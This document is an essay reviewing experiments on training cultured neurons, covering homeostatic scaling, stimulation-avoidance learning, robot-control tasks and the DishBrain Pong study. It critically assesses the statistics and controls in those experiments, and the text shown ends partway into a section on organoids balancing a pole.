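A training session for a culture often lasts minutes. Hebbian plasticity, the synaptic change thought to underlie learning, depends on the joint activity of the two neurons at a synapse and can occur within seconds to minutes. Scaling takes hours to days, according to *Cell-Type-Specific Synaptic Scaling Mechanisms Differentially Contribute to Associative Learning*. In the baclofen experiment, the networks' firing rate recovered by about 56 percentage points in the first day. At that pace, it would recover by less than half a point in a 10-minute session, even after a drug had almost silenced the network. Scaling is therefore a poor explanation for a culture that goes wrong within a session, but it could more plausibly affect what remains the next day.

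In *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, Zenke and Gerstner (2017) point out that Hebbian plasticity tends to run away, since stronger synapses cause more joint firing, which strengthens them further. In simulations, homeostasis as slow as that measured in experiments can't prevent this. They suggest that neurons also have rapid safeguards, such as weakening a neuron's other synapses when it fires very fast. Such safeguards could interfere with training while it is under way.

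Even over several days, restoring the average firing rate need not undo what a culture has learned. A trainer usually cares about which neurons respond to which stimulus, and many different patterns of connection produce the same average, as the drifting neurons show. Restoring the average conflicts with training if the task requires the whole network to be unusually active or quiet for a long time. Drift may also cause a culture to lose its training after a rest, without any drive having opposed it, if most neurons in an undisturbed dish change their rates within two days.

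Some experiments come close to testing whether regulation and training can coexist. Ocio-Moliner, Haeb and colleagues (*Reorganization of Burst Initiation Zones as a Signature of Stimulation-Induced Plasticity*, 2026) stimulated a few neighbouring points in cultures of rat cortex with ten pulses at a time, every 10 seconds for 200 seconds. This shifted where the cultures' spontaneous bursts began, and the shift was still present an hour later, but the mean firing rate did not change. So a network can reorganize while its average activity holds steady, although an hour is too short for scaling to have had much effect. The stimulation was also very different from training, because the researchers could not predict where the bursts would move. Le Feber and colleagues did use a training protocol, and it always changed the connections in their cultures much more than random stimulation or no stimulation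 did, even when the culture failed to learn the task.

In *Emergent functions of noise-driven spontaneous activity*, Ikeda, Akita and Takahashi (2025) studied what happens to a stimulus memory as a network returns to criticality, a state in which activity neither dies out nor grows as it spreads from neuron to neuron. They applied four stimulus patterns to a simulated network of 100 neurons, 900 times each over an hour. This pushed the network away from criticality, but about two hours of spontaneous activity brought it back. A decoder could then identify the pattern from the network's firing for longer after a stimulus than it could before the repeated stimulation. Eight cultures of rat neurons behaved similarly, with stronger stimulus-specific responses after a period of spontaneous activity.

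In this case, regulation and memory improved together. But the memory was a brief echo of each stimulus, much less than a learned skill. The simulation also did not include slow scaling. It restored its balance through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens or weakens a synapse according to which of its two neurons fires first.

The best evidence about scaling and learned behaviour comes from animals. Researchers taught animals to avoid saccharin, and at first the animals also avoided other unfamiliar tastes. Over many hours the aversion narrowed to saccharin, while synapses in the taste area of the cortex scaled down. When the researchers blocked this scaling, initial learning was unaffected but the animals avoided the other tastes for longer, so scaling was making the memory more precise. But *Strong Aversive Conditioning Triggers a Long-Lasting Generalized Aversion* reports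 that after very strong conditioning, both the broad aversion and the strengthened synapses persisted.

In these results, an animal whose homeostatic scaling fails applies the right lesson too widely rather than pursuing another goal. The hypothesis of competing goals doesn't anticipate this link between homeostasis and generalization. Homeostasis can also change how readily a network learns. *Single Synapse LTP*, a review, describes brain slices in which 48 hours of silence left small synapses able to grow in response to stimuli that would normally be too weak. The same training protocol might therefore produce different results depending on the tissue's activity over the previous two days.

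### Is regulation already a goal?

Some biologists would say that a culture that maintains its firing rate already has a very simple goal. In *The scaling of goals via homeostasis*, Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2022) describe homeostatic loops as minimal goal-directed behaviour and propose that evolution built larger goals by scaling up the set points of single cells. In their simulation, cells that each regulated their own metabolism evolved into tissues that solved the "French flag problem", in which cells must form the right regions along the length of a body. The tissues could recover from disturbances and stayed stable for a long time, although the simulation had not selected for either ability. They also sometimes remodelled suddenly, long after they had settled, and the researchers then observed something very similar in regenerating flatworms.

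The simulation makes it plausible that small set points can develop into larger goals. It gives weaker support to the idea that a culture has such a goal now, because evolution produced the larger goals in the simulation, and nothing has selected a network of separated, replated neurons for using its set points to control a robot or a game.

The opposing view is that regulating a variable inside a cell is different from acting on the world to regulate it. A silenced neuron strengthens its synapses whether or not this has any effect outside the dish. A fixed rule, such as "strengthen synapses when input falls", explains the recovery at least as well as a goal does, so the test for goal-directed behaviour that Langosco and colleagues proposed would not favour the goal explanation. Recovery alone is also not enough to show a drive as homeostatic reinforcement learning defines it, because the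 culture must also learn from the recovery.

Part of this disagreement is about what "goal" means. If it means any state that a system returns to after a disturbance, the baclofen experiment shows that cultures have one. The stricter meaning, which requires the system to act on its surroundings to reach that state, is more useful for studying competing objectives because a trainer's goal concerns what the culture does to something outside itself. A network receiving too much stimulation could weaken its synapses or learn an action that stops the stimulation, and only the second would show that it uses behaviour to maintain its set point.

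The set-point experiments suggest a way to test whether cultures act to regulate themselves. Researchers could lower the firing rate of two cultures to the same level, one with teriflunomide and the other with a small dose of baclofen. The first would then be at its new set point, while the second would be below its unchanged set point and need a day or two to recover. Each culture could then trigger extra excitatory stimulation by producing a particular pattern of activity. If cultures act to regulate themselves, only the one on baclofen should learn to produce the pattern. Control cultures would receive the same drugs and stimulation regardless of what they did, to rule out that stimulation alone produces the pattern. If the baclofen culture's firing rate recovered but it never learned to trigger the stimulation, that would favour the view that its regulation is purely internal, provided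 that it could learn such a pattern.

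## Do cultured neurons learn to escape stimulation, or to ignore it?

That experiment would let a culture switch stimulation on. Researchers have mostly done the reverse, stimulating a culture until it does what they want and then stopping. Cultures often seem to learn this way, which suggests that the end of stimulation works like a reward and that neural tissue has a built-in tendency to avoid stimulation. But a culture can also reduce the effect of stimulation by responding to it less, as happened in the failed runs of the Tokyo robot.

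### Stimulate until the culture responds

Shahaf and Marom introduced the method in *Learning in networks of cortical neurons* (2001), using cultures of 10,000–50,000 rat neurons. They sent slow electrical pulses through one electrode and monitored another that at first responded to only about one pulse in ten. A response was a spike 40–60 milliseconds after a pulse. Once the monitored electrode had responded to two of the last ten pulses, they stopped the pulses for 5 minutes and then began a new cycle. Over 10 to 12 cycles, the cultures met this criterion progressively sooner. The cultures did not improve when the pulses stopped regardless of their responses.

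The criterion is easy to meet by luck. If an electrode responds to each pulse independently with probability 0.1, it will reach two responses in ten after about 26 pulses on average. So a single success means little, and the evidence for learning is that the number of pulses needed falls over many cycles.

Marom and Shahaf explained the results by a "stimulus regulation principle". Stimulation makes a network keep changing its connections, and when stimulation stops, the network keeps the connections it has at that moment. Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami (2017), in *Learning by stimulation avoidance*, cite Hull as one origin of this principle, but it differs from Hull's rule because the end of stimulation only stops the changes and does not strengthen any connections.

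Sinapayen and colleagues object to the stimulus regulation principle. They argue that one cycle should be enough if a network keeps its successful connections, and that each cycle should destroy the last one's progress if stimulation scrambles connections. A random search could still improve gradually if each cycle scrambled the network only a little, but the principle does not explain why good connections should survive better than bad ones. *Representation and Learning in Neuronal Networks*, a review of learning in cultures, divides learning into exploration and a phase in which the network recognises or consolidates the right response. The stimulus regulation principle describes the first phase much better than the second.

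### How many cultures learn?

According to Sinapayen and colleagues, all of Shahaf and Marom's cultures learned the simple task, but only half learned a selective version in which a second group of neurons had to stay quiet. Other laboratories have had less success with the simple task.

Le Feber and colleagues attempted the training 16 times. In three cultures they found no suitable electrode to train, and they abandoned three more because the network's response to the pulses faded quickly. Of the remaining ten, five showed a learning curve, three needed few pulses from the start, and two fluctuated without a trend. So 20% of the usable experiments clearly failed, but only 5 of the 16 attempts showed improvement.

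Even those five did not improve steadily. The number of pulses needed fell at first, rose again around the 20th cycle and then settled at a low level. Shahaf and Marom's original curves ended before this point. Le Feber and colleagues suggest that a network tends toward a balance between its connections and its activity, and that the rise reflects a conflict between this balance and the change the trainer wanted. This is close to the hypothesis of a competing objective, but they did not measure the balance independently, and the networks eventually did what the trainer wanted.

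Pimashkin, Gladkov and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive enhancement of learning protocol in hippocampal cultured networks*, tried to train electrodes that were more active in mouse cultures. They recorded how each electrode responded when the culture had no control over the pulses, then set the criterion at a level that electrode had reached only 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the time. Six of the 24 experiments succeeded, all of them among the nine that used the 15% criterion. In the failed experiments, the time needed to meet the criterion stayed near the 10-minute limit.

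All six successes used the same criterion, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. An easy criterion gives little information because the culture often meets it by chance, while a strict one may be too hard to meet. But Pimashkin and colleagues counted an experiment as a success if the time needed to meet the criterion fell sharply, then reported that this time fell significantly more in the successes than in control runs. Because they selected the successes by this fall, the comparison is circular and gives only weak evidence of learning. Three of the six cultures still met the criterion quickly 4–6 hours later, which is more convincing.

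In the successful cultures, responses increased across the whole network, and the increase at the trained electrode was not significantly different from the rest. The trainers had not quite intended this general rise in responsiveness, but it was enough to stop the pulses.

### How spike timing can make a network avoid stimulation

Sinapayen and colleagues propose a mechanism that needs neither a reward signal nor a search. It relies on spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In a common version of this rule, the change in a synapse for a gap of Δt milliseconds between the two neurons' spikes is

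strengthening = A₊(1 − 1/τ₊)^Δt, if the receiving neuron fires second

weakening = A₋(1 − 1/τ₋)^Δt, if the receiving neuron fires first.

The A values set the size of the change, and the τ values set how quickly it shrinks as the gap grows. In the symmetric version, both A values are 1 and both τ values are 20, so each extra millisecond reduces the change by 5%.

In a simple example, an input neuron fires at every pulse and excites an output neuron. Pulses arrive every 10 milliseconds, and the output neuron fires 5 milliseconds after one of them, which strengthens the synapse by 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If the pulses continue, the input neuron fires again 5 milliseconds after the output neuron, which weakens the synapse by the same amount and cancels the gain. But if the output neuron's spike switches off the pulses for a second, the input neuron does not fire again soon enough to cause any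 noticeable weakening. The synapse stays stronger, so the output neuron becomes more likely to fire after the next pulse.

Masumori's doctoral thesis, *Homeostasis by Action, Prediction, Selection in Embodied Neural Networks*, adds a "hidden" neuron that also receives signals from the input neuron but has no effect on the pulses. Another pulse usually follows the hidden neuron's spikes, so the connection to it strengthens and weakens by roughly equal amounts. Only the connection to the output neuron, whose firing stops the pulses, grows. If the output neuron's firing instead starts the pulses, the input neuron repeatedly fires just after it, and the connection between them weakens. The network therefore learns to do things that end stimulation and to stop doing things that start it.

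Sinapayen and colleagues simulated three interconnected neurons, with one as input, one as output and one in between. When the output neuron's firing ended the stimulation, the direct connection from input to output grew fastest, even if it started weaker than the others. When they fixed the direct connection at zero, the network built up the indirect route. When the output neuron's firing started the stimulation, the direct connection shrank away.

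This resembles Hull's rule, because the network repeats whatever came before relief. But the network's learning rule contains no measure of relief and no comparison with a set point. The end of stimulation only prevents the next pulse from weakening the synapse. An observer could describe the result as a drive to avoid stimulation, although a fixed local rule explains it completely.

The mechanism also depends heavily on the pulse rate, which makes it hard to apply to real cultures. The table shows the change in the synapse when the output neuron fires 5 milliseconds after a pulse. The asymmetric version, which Masumori and colleagues used to explain fading responses, has stronger and longer-lasting weakening (A₋ = 1.1, τ₋ = 24).

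| What happens after the output spike | Time to next pulse | Net change, symmetric rule | Net change, asymmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulses continue at 100 per second | 5 ms | 0 | −0.12 |
| Pulses stop for a second | 1,000 ms | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Pulses continue at 1 per second | 995 ms | +0.77 | +0.77 |

Whether the output neuron stops the pulses makes a large difference at 100 pulses per second but none at one per second, a typical rate for cultures, because the next pulse then comes too late to weaken the synapse. At the slower rate, two neurons following this rule would strengthen their connection whether or not they controlled the stimulation. In real networks, one pulse can set off a burst in which the input neuron fires several more times. The mechanism might work through such bursts, but the simple derivation does not show that it does.

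### Meeting the criterion without doing the task

Sinapayen and colleagues then tried Shahaf and Marom's selective task on simulated networks of 100 neurons. They stimulated ten input neurons 1,000 times a second and monitored two ten-neuron output groups, A and B. The stimulation stopped when at least four neurons in A and fewer than four in B fired in the same millisecond, or after 10 seconds if this had not happened. It resumed 1–2 seconds later.

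By this measure, 18 of 20 networks learned the task, and they eventually took an average of 0.39 seconds to stop the stimulation. But group B, which should have stayed quiet, increased its firing just as much as group A, only at different moments. The criterion required A to fire without B in a single millisecond, which a network can achieve with both groups highly active. This is a specification failure, because the feedback rewarded what the networks did.

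The same thing may have happened in the original cultures that passed the selective task. Sinapayen and colleagues point out that Shahaf and Marom did not specifically discuss the two groups' firing rates.

To correct the behaviour, Sinapayen and colleagues changed the feedback. Whenever a neuron in B fired, they stimulated nearly all the excitatory neurons outside B for 10 milliseconds. They also suppressed the network-wide bursts in which A and B fire together, because these prevent the rule from adjusting the two groups' connections separately. Group A then fired more and group B less, as intended. With burst suppression alone, A became the more active group in some networks and B in others.

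In another simulation, a network steered a robot that received stimulation near walls. At the end of training, the robot spent 43% of its time near a wall, compared with 64% when the stimulation was constant. Constant stimulation also meant far more stimulation overall, so in a further control, the robot received the same average amount as in the first condition but could not influence it. That robot spent more than 80% of its time near walls. At least in simulation, then, time spent near walls depends on whether the robot can control the stimulation, and not just on how much it receives.

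### When escape fails

Masumori and colleagues tested whether spike timing alone produces avoidance in living cultures of only 47 to 110 cells. If it does, a culture should not need tens of thousands of neurons to learn avoidance. Their chip had 11,011 electrodes, which let them choose and record individual cells.

Their easier task used a virtual robot that moved along a line. When it reached a wall, the chip stimulated two or ten input neurons once a second. If more than five of ten output neurons fired within a set time after a pulse, the robot turned around and the pulses stopped. The researchers chose output neurons that did not respond this way at the start. In six experiments with three cultures, the time the robot took to turn fell quickly over ten encounters and stayed low. When the pulses stopped at random instead, the time did not settle at a low level.

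The harder task used a wheeled robot in an arena 60 centimetres square. The chip sent at most ten pulses a second to each input neuron, and the culture had to fire differently on its two sides to turn the robot. Masumori and colleagues ran six experiments on three cultures and lost one experiment to a technical fault. They counted an experiment as successful if the time the robot took to get away from a wall fell by at least 30% between the first and last 10 minutes. Two of the remaining five met this criterion.

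In the three failures, the culture's response to the pulses was weaker in the last 5 minutes than in the first 5. In the virtual task, responses also weakened on average when the pulses stopped at random, but grew when the culture was in control. The input neurons kept responding to the pulses throughout, but the neurons they connect to responded less. This suggests that the connections from the input neurons had weakened, not that the electrodes had failed or the input neurons were exhausted.

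Masumori and colleagues conclude that a network that can't learn to stop a stimulus isolates the neurons that receive it. They describe this as drawing a boundary between the network and the outside world, where stimuli the network can control become part of the "self" and the rest stay outside and eventually lose their influence. *Spiking neural networks produce informational closure by stimulus avoidance* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2023) extends this idea in simulations. Roughly, a system is informationally closed if its own state predicts what it will do next and information about its surroundings adds little to that prediction.

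To reproduce the fading, Masumori and colleagues simulated a network with the asymmetric rule. The total weakening over all possible gaps is roughly A₋ × τ₋ = 26, compared with 20 for strengthening, so randomly timed spikes weaken a synapse on average. If the network can't control the stimulation, the input neurons fire at times unrelated to the other neurons' activity, and their outgoing connections shrink almost to zero. If it can, the well-timed pauses protect the useful connections, which grow. With the symmetric rule, connections grew in both cases.

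One synaptic rule can therefore produce both escape and fading, and fading doesn't require a failed attempt to escape first. But the rule only works if strengthening and weakening are properly balanced. When the researchers made weakening much stronger, with A₋ = 1.4 and τ₋ = 30, nearly all connections disappeared and the network learned nothing. The effect still occurred with values closer to those measured in real neurons.

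The stimulation rate in the model also doesn't match the experiment. Masumori and colleagues calculate that fading requires about 20 pulses a second in the two-neuron case, but it occurred at one pulse a second in the cultures in the virtual task. They acknowledge the mismatch and suggest that the condition changes in larger networks. The model shows that a spike-timing rule can cause this kind of fading, but until someone explains how the condition changes, it doesn't show that the rule caused the fading in the cultures.

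### How strong is the evidence?

The p-values in Masumori and colleagues' paper look too small for the number of experiments. They report that responses fell with p = 0.012 for six experiments with random pauses and p = 0.023 for the three failed robot runs, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares before and after in each pair. If there is no real change, six pairs have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely combinations of rises and falls, so the smallest exact two-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.031. A one-sided test, which counts only falls as evidence, has a minimum of 1/64, or about 0.016. With three pairs, the limits are 0.25 and 0.125.

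An approximate version of the test does not explain the discrepancy either, since its smallest possible one-sided p-value for three pairs is about 0.054. The reported values probably come from more data points than there were experiments, such as several neurons or time periods from each run. The paper gives only the number of experiments as n, so the unit of analysis is unclear. Neurons in the same culture influence each other, so they are not independent evidence. Even the experiments are not fully independent, because each set of six used only three cultures.

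A fairer summary of the robot result is that responses fell in all three failures. If rises and falls were equally likely, all three would fall one time in eight. The result is worth following up, but it is weak evidence by itself.

### Ordinary adaptation

Neurons commonly respond less to a repeated stimulus, whether or not the animal can do anything about it, which physiologists call sensory adaptation. Masumori and colleagues discuss it but do not really treat it as a rival explanation. They argue that the decline looks like slow adaptation caused by weakening synapses, rather than the brief fatigue that follows rapid firing, because it lasted more than 20 minutes and spared the input neurons. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open whether the decline has anything to do with a failure to escape.

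If the fading is ordinary adaptation, it should depend mainly on how often the pulses come, and there is good evidence that it does. Le Feber and colleagues cite earlier work in which responses usually declined at more than one pulse every 3 seconds, and Pimashkin and colleagues cite several studies that found suppression at one per second or more. The virtual robot's cultures received one pulse per second and the wheeled robot's received up to ten, so responses should fade in both tasks even if the cultures have no tendency to avoid stimulation.

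Slower pulses do not always have this effect, even when the culture can't control them. Pimashkin and colleagues stimulated cultures about once every 17–20 seconds without giving them any control, in 14 cases for more than 7 hours, and the time to reach the criterion stayed fairly stable. They had screened out cultures whose responses changed, so we can't tell from this how common stability is. Still, some cultures kept responding for hours to a stimulus they couldn't stop, which counts against a general principle that networks isolate such inputs.

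Fading also occurs in cultures that do learn. Le Feber and colleagues continued each session until the whole network's response had dropped below 80% of its initial level in three cycles in a row, so the response had weakened in both the successful and the unsuccessful cultures.

The best evidence against ordinary adaptation is that responses in the virtual task grew when the culture had control and shrank when it didn't, at the same pulse rate. Later work also links learning to stronger responses. For instance, *Learning populations with hubs govern the initiation and propagation of spontaneous bursts* found more firing after each pulse once cultures had been trained. But a culture that learns to stop the pulses also receives fewer of them, so it has less to adapt to. The control condition in the virtual task stopped pulses at random and did not match the number or timing of the pulses that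 the learners received.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Masumori and colleagues suppose that the cultures failed to escape and then began to ignore the pulses. The responses could equally have faded first, leaving too little activity to steer the robot away from the walls. Le Feber and colleagues warn of this problem, since a declining response would hide any learning. A robot that is slow to turn away also spends longer near the wall and receives more pulses, which would cause further adaptation.

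A yoked control would distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would record the pulses that one culture receives while it learns to escape, then play the same sequence to a second culture that cannot control them. If only the second culture's response faded, lack of control would be the likely cause, but if both faded equally, adaptation alone could explain it. Sinapayen and colleagues' robot simulation used a similar control that matched only the average amount of stimulation, and it did not test for fading. For now, ordinary adaptation explains the fading at least as well as stimulation avoidance does, with fewer assumptions.

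### What this means for a trainer

Whatever causes the fading, a culture trained with unwanted stimulation can reduce the disturbance in two ways. It can act as the trainer wants, which reduces the number of pulses, or it can become unresponsive, which reduces the effect of each pulse on the rest of the network. If the culture's learning depends only on how much the pulses disturb it, the protocol doesn't favor acting over becoming unresponsive, even though only acting is useful to the trainer.

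The usual time limit makes this worse. In le Feber and colleagues' version, the pulses stopped after 10 minutes even if the culture had not responded correctly, so an unresponsive culture got the same 5-minute rest, only later. The wheeled robot experiment was stricter, because the pulses continued for as long as the robot stayed near the wall.

Whether unresponsiveness counts as a specification failure depends on what we take the feedback to be. If it is the presence or absence of pulses, the trainer specified the task correctly and the unresponsive culture failed to learn it. If it is the disturbance that the pulses cause inside the network, the feedback improves whether the culture escapes the pulses or ignores them, and it doesn't capture what the trainer wants. We can't choose between these definitions by looking at the stimulator alone, because the same pulse has less effect after the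 connections have weakened.

Even a network that learns to escape stimulation may not do what the trainer wants. Sinapayen and colleagues note that such a network could cut off every source of stimulation, which is known as the dark room problem. For example, a robot that had to explore an arena could avoid all stimulation by staying in the middle. The silent condition of DishBrain, a later experiment with the game Pong, helps to address the separate question of whether cultures prefer silence.

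Trainers can at least watch for unresponsiveness while it develops. One way, suggested by Masumori and colleagues' recordings, is to compare the input neurons' own spikes with the activity they later trigger elsewhere, because a drop in only the later activity suggests weakened connections. Less frequent pulses may also help, and le Feber and colleagues reduced theirs to one every 5 seconds when responses began to decline. However, this slows training. At that rate, a 10-minute cycle contains only 120 pulses, and their training sessions lasted more than 5 hours on average.

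## What did the Pong and pole-balancing experiments show?

The best-known attempt to train cultured neurons punished failure with pulses of stimulation instead of rewarding success by stopping them. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected cultures to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. They reported that this system, DishBrain, learned within five minutes. Yaron and colleagues describe an earlier system in which cultures learned to keep a simulated aircraft stable. DishBrain is more useful here because one version of the experiment followed each miss with a period of no stimulation, which should have taught the cultures to miss if neural tissue simply learns to avoid stimulation.

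### How a culture plays Pong

Kagan and colleagues grew cultures on a chip with about 26,000 electrodes, using either about 800,000 cells from the cortex of mouse embryos or a similar layer of human neurons made from stem cells. Eight of the electrodes delivered pulses that encoded the ball's position. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 per second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 when it reached the paddle's side. Every 10 milliseconds, software compared the activity of two "motor" regions and moved the paddle up if one was more active or down if the other was. Few cultures are equally active in both regions, so the software also rescaled each region's activity towards a target of 20 spikes per second.

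When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together at 100 pulses per second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received pulses at random places and times for 4 seconds, at twice the usual voltage. Stimulation then paused for another 4 seconds and the ball restarted in a random direction.

### Free energy and surprise

This feedback comes from the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who co-wrote the DishBrain paper. According to the theory, any system that organises itself and stays separate from its surroundings behaves as if it had a model of the world and were minimizing a quantity called variational free energy. In its usual form,

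free energy = −log p(o) + gap,

where o is the sensory input and p(o) is the probability of that input under the model. The first term is the surprise. The gap measures how far the system's beliefs about the causes of the input are from the best ones its model allows. It is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

If a pulse is equally likely to come from any of eight electrodes, its location carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise. If every pulse comes from all eight at once, the location carries none. A system can reduce its free energy by improving its beliefs, or it can act to make its input easier to predict, which the theory calls active inference. "Belief" here is a mathematical description of the system's internal state and does not imply thought. Kagan and colleagues predicted that cultures would come to avoid activity that led to unpredictable pulses, and would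 therefore return the ball.

Surprise is closely related to drive. Keramati and Gutkin assumed that the probability of an internal state is proportional to e^(−D), where D is the drive, so drive equals surprise (the negative log of that probability) plus a constant. But a drive concerns a variable the body has to regulate, such as water or temperature, while the DishBrain prediction concerns the predictability of input from a game the culture had only just encountered.

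A culture spends weeks in a dish before anyone stimulates it, so silence is the least surprising input relative to its whole history. Under the free energy principle, silence is surprising only if the culture's model is about the game, where silence means that the ball is about to restart in a random direction. The principle does not by itself determine which model a culture has.

### Did the cultures learn?

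The main experiment consisted of 399 sessions of 20 minutes each. Mouse cultures played 101 of them and human cultures 138. The controls were 80 sessions on chips that contained only liquid, 42 in which a culture moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and 38 in which random software noise moved the paddle. Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes with the remaining 15. Average rally length rose in the mouse and human cultures but in none of the controls, and by the later period both kinds of culture had longer rallies than every control group. They also missed fewer serves. Chips with kidney-derived cells, which are electrically inactive, showed no improvement either.

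Some of the improvement in the human cultures came from a bad start. In the first 5 minutes they played worse than the random software, although a network that has learned nothing should play at about chance level. The ball's pulses may at first have pushed the paddle in the wrong direction. If the response to those pulses then faded, as responses often do at more than one pulse per second, play would have risen to chance level without any learning. Fading can't explain why average rallies became longer than in the controls. But in the number of rallies with more than three hits, the human cultures ended up ahead of only the random software, while the mouse cultures beat all three control groups.

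The statistics also make the result look stronger than it is. For the human cultures, Kagan and colleagues report t = 10.44 and p = 3.92 × 10⁻¹⁹. A t-test gives that p-value for 138 independent sessions, but these sessions came from only 11 cultures, and sessions from the same culture resemble each other. The mouse sessions came from nine cultures. The tiny p-value shouldn't add confidence, but an improvement across 20 cultures from two species is still decent evidence that something changed during play.

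Average firing across the cultures did not change during play. The correlation between the two motor regions fell over the first 5 minutes and then levelled off, which Kagan and colleagues take as a sign of "a degree of homeostasis". The trend accounts for about 1% of the variation, so this is very weak evidence. The stable average is more interesting because it suggests that a culture can change how it plays without disturbing the variable that homeostatic plasticity is best known for regulating.

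### Silence after a miss

A second experiment, with 486 sessions over three days, varied the feedback. In all three conditions, the culture received pulses indicating the ball's position. Kagan and colleagues compared each culture's rally length with its own rally length at rest, when it received no stimulation.

| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Change within a session | Rallies late in a session |
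|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | short burst of regular pulses | random pulses, then a random restart | improved | longest |
| Silent | nothing added | silence of the same length, then a random restart | no significant change | shorter than with stimulus, longer than with no feedback |
| No feedback | nothing added | ball bounces off the wall and play continues | no significant change | shortest |

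Stimulation avoidance predicts that cultures in the silent condition should have become worse at Pong, because a miss cuts off the pulses just when they are most frequent, as the ball reaches the paddle's side. The spike-timing rule that Sinapayen and colleagues used gives a rough estimate of the effect. At 40 pulses per second, pulses are 25 milliseconds apart. If a motor neuron fires 5 milliseconds after a pulse and play continues, the next pulse comes 20 milliseconds later, and the net strengthening is 0.95⁵ − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.42. If a miss brings silence instead, nothing is subtracted and the strengthening is about 0.77. The rule therefore favours whatever the culture was doing just before it missed.

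Cultures whose stimulation stopped after a miss did not get significantly worse at Pong, and late in the session they played better than cultures with no feedback. This is evidence against the simple view that tissue learns to do whatever ends stimulation. But their play did not improve significantly either, so the result does not show that they learned to avoid silence.

The standard condition supports the same conclusion. During play, the culture received an average of about 22 pulses per second, or 176 in 8 seconds, assuming the ball spent equal time at every distance. The 8 seconds after a miss contained 20 pulses, or at most 160 if the stated rate of 5 per second applied to each electrode separately. A miss thus reduced the number of pulses in this condition too, yet the cultures improved. The random pulses had twice the voltage, so they may have disturbed the culture more. Explaining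 the improvement by stimulation avoidance would then require a measure of disturbance other than the pulse count.

Kagan and colleagues attribute the ranking of the three conditions to how predictable the consequence of a miss was. Random pulses are the least predictable, silence followed by a random restart is more predictable, and a ball that keeps bouncing is fully predictable. The cultures played better when the consequence was less predictable, which fits this explanation, but other explanations also fit the ranking.

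The silent condition removed both the random pulses that followed a miss in the stimulus condition and the regular burst that followed a hit. The burst could have strengthened the connections that had just produced the hit, while the random pulses disrupted those that had produced a miss. Kagan and colleagues mention this possibility and suggest it may be how free energy gets minimized. But if ordinary synaptic plasticity produces the result, the cultures don't need a tendency to avoid surprise. Testing the burst and the random pulses separately would have shown which one mattered.

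The advantage of silence over no feedback is harder to interpret. With no feedback the ball never restarts, so the two conditions are slightly different games. A ball on a fixed path may keep returning to places the paddle seldom reaches. That bias should have been present from the start, but the groups did not differ in the first 5 minutes. A firing-rate drive could also explain the advantage, because silence removes input the culture has been receiving and might push its activity below a set point. But the experiment did not test this, and homeostatic plasticity is normally far too slow to produce learning in 20 minutes.

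### Which entropy should the culture minimize?

Kagan and colleagues also tried to measure the cultures' average surprise. As a proxy, they used the information entropy of the neurons' responses, which is roughly how varied and unpredictable the firing was. In the main experiment, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random pulses, as they had predicted.

In the silent condition, entropy per spike also rose after the silence, and it ended up higher than after the random pulses. If response entropy measures the surprise that a culture learns to avoid, cultures should have learned more from silence than from the random pulses, but they improved only with the pulses. Kagan and colleagues respond that a culture's internal entropy need not match the entropy of its input, and that minimizing entropy may be too simple an account of adaptive behaviour. They call the results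 supportive but "not conclusive".

The finding may also be an artefact of the measure, because dividing entropy by the number of spikes makes surprise look higher in a quiet network. With 2 bits of entropy and 100 spikes, the measure is 0.02 bits per spike, but if silence reduces the spikes to 40 and the entropy stays the same, it rises to 0.05. The finding is therefore a weak objection to the free energy principle, but a stronger one to using response entropy as evidence for it, because Kagan and colleagues count a rise as confirmation in one condition and explain it away in the other. To test the theory with cultures, researchers have to decide in advance whose entropy to measure and how.

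### Sentience, and a gel that learned Pong

The paper's title drew as much attention as its data. Thirty neuroscientists objected to the words "intelligence" and "sentience" in a letter to the journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Kagan and colleagues replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*.

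Much of this dispute is about semantics. Kagan and colleagues define sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Many people use the word for the capacity to feel, which rally length doesn't measure. Under the paper's definition, a culture whose response to pulses merely faded would arguably count as sentient, since fading is an adaptive internal change in response to input. The definition therefore can't distinguish a network that learned the game from one that stopped reacting to it. Kagan and colleagues also use "goal-directed" broadly, for any change in activity that improves play. They didn't change the game after training to find out what the cultures were pursuing, as researchers did in CoinRun by moving the coin.

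*Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, cites work in which a hydrogel, a water-swollen polymer, improved at Pong when researchers connected it electrically to the game. The paper treats this result as a reason for careful controls, since a gel has no synapses and nothing to gain from returning a ball. The gel may have improved simply because past stimulation changed how it responded to later stimulation. A material with that kind of memory can drift towards better play if the feedback loop happens to favour it.

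DishBrain's controls deal with part of this problem. The liquid-only chips did not improve, so the electronics alone did not cause the cultures' improvement. This was a real danger in the pilot studies, where a filter meant to hide the stimulation pulses from the recording sometimes failed, and the software could count its own pulses as neural activity. Kagan and colleagues replaced the filter before the main experiment. But a liquid probably retains less trace of past stimulation than a gel, so it is not a perfect control for passive memory. A yoked culture would be a better one. Kagan and colleagues list stimulation "decoupled from the environment" as future work.

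The neurons may still have learned, but the hydrogel result shows that better scores in a closed loop are weak evidence about what goal, if any, the material in the loop has.

### Balancing a pole

Robbins and colleagues used organoids instead of flat cultures and cartpole instead of Pong. Cartpole is a standard control problem in which a cart moves left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. They posted a preprint in December 2024, and *Cell Reports* published the study in 2026.

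The organoids came from mouse stem cells. Robbins and colleagues first stimulated individual neurons 50 times each and recorded which others responded within about 10 milliseconds. From this map they picked two input neurons and two output neurons with strong direct connections. The pole's angle θ set the pulse rates of the inputs:

f₁ = [7(0.15 − sin θ)]² and f₂ = [7(0.15 + sin θ)]².

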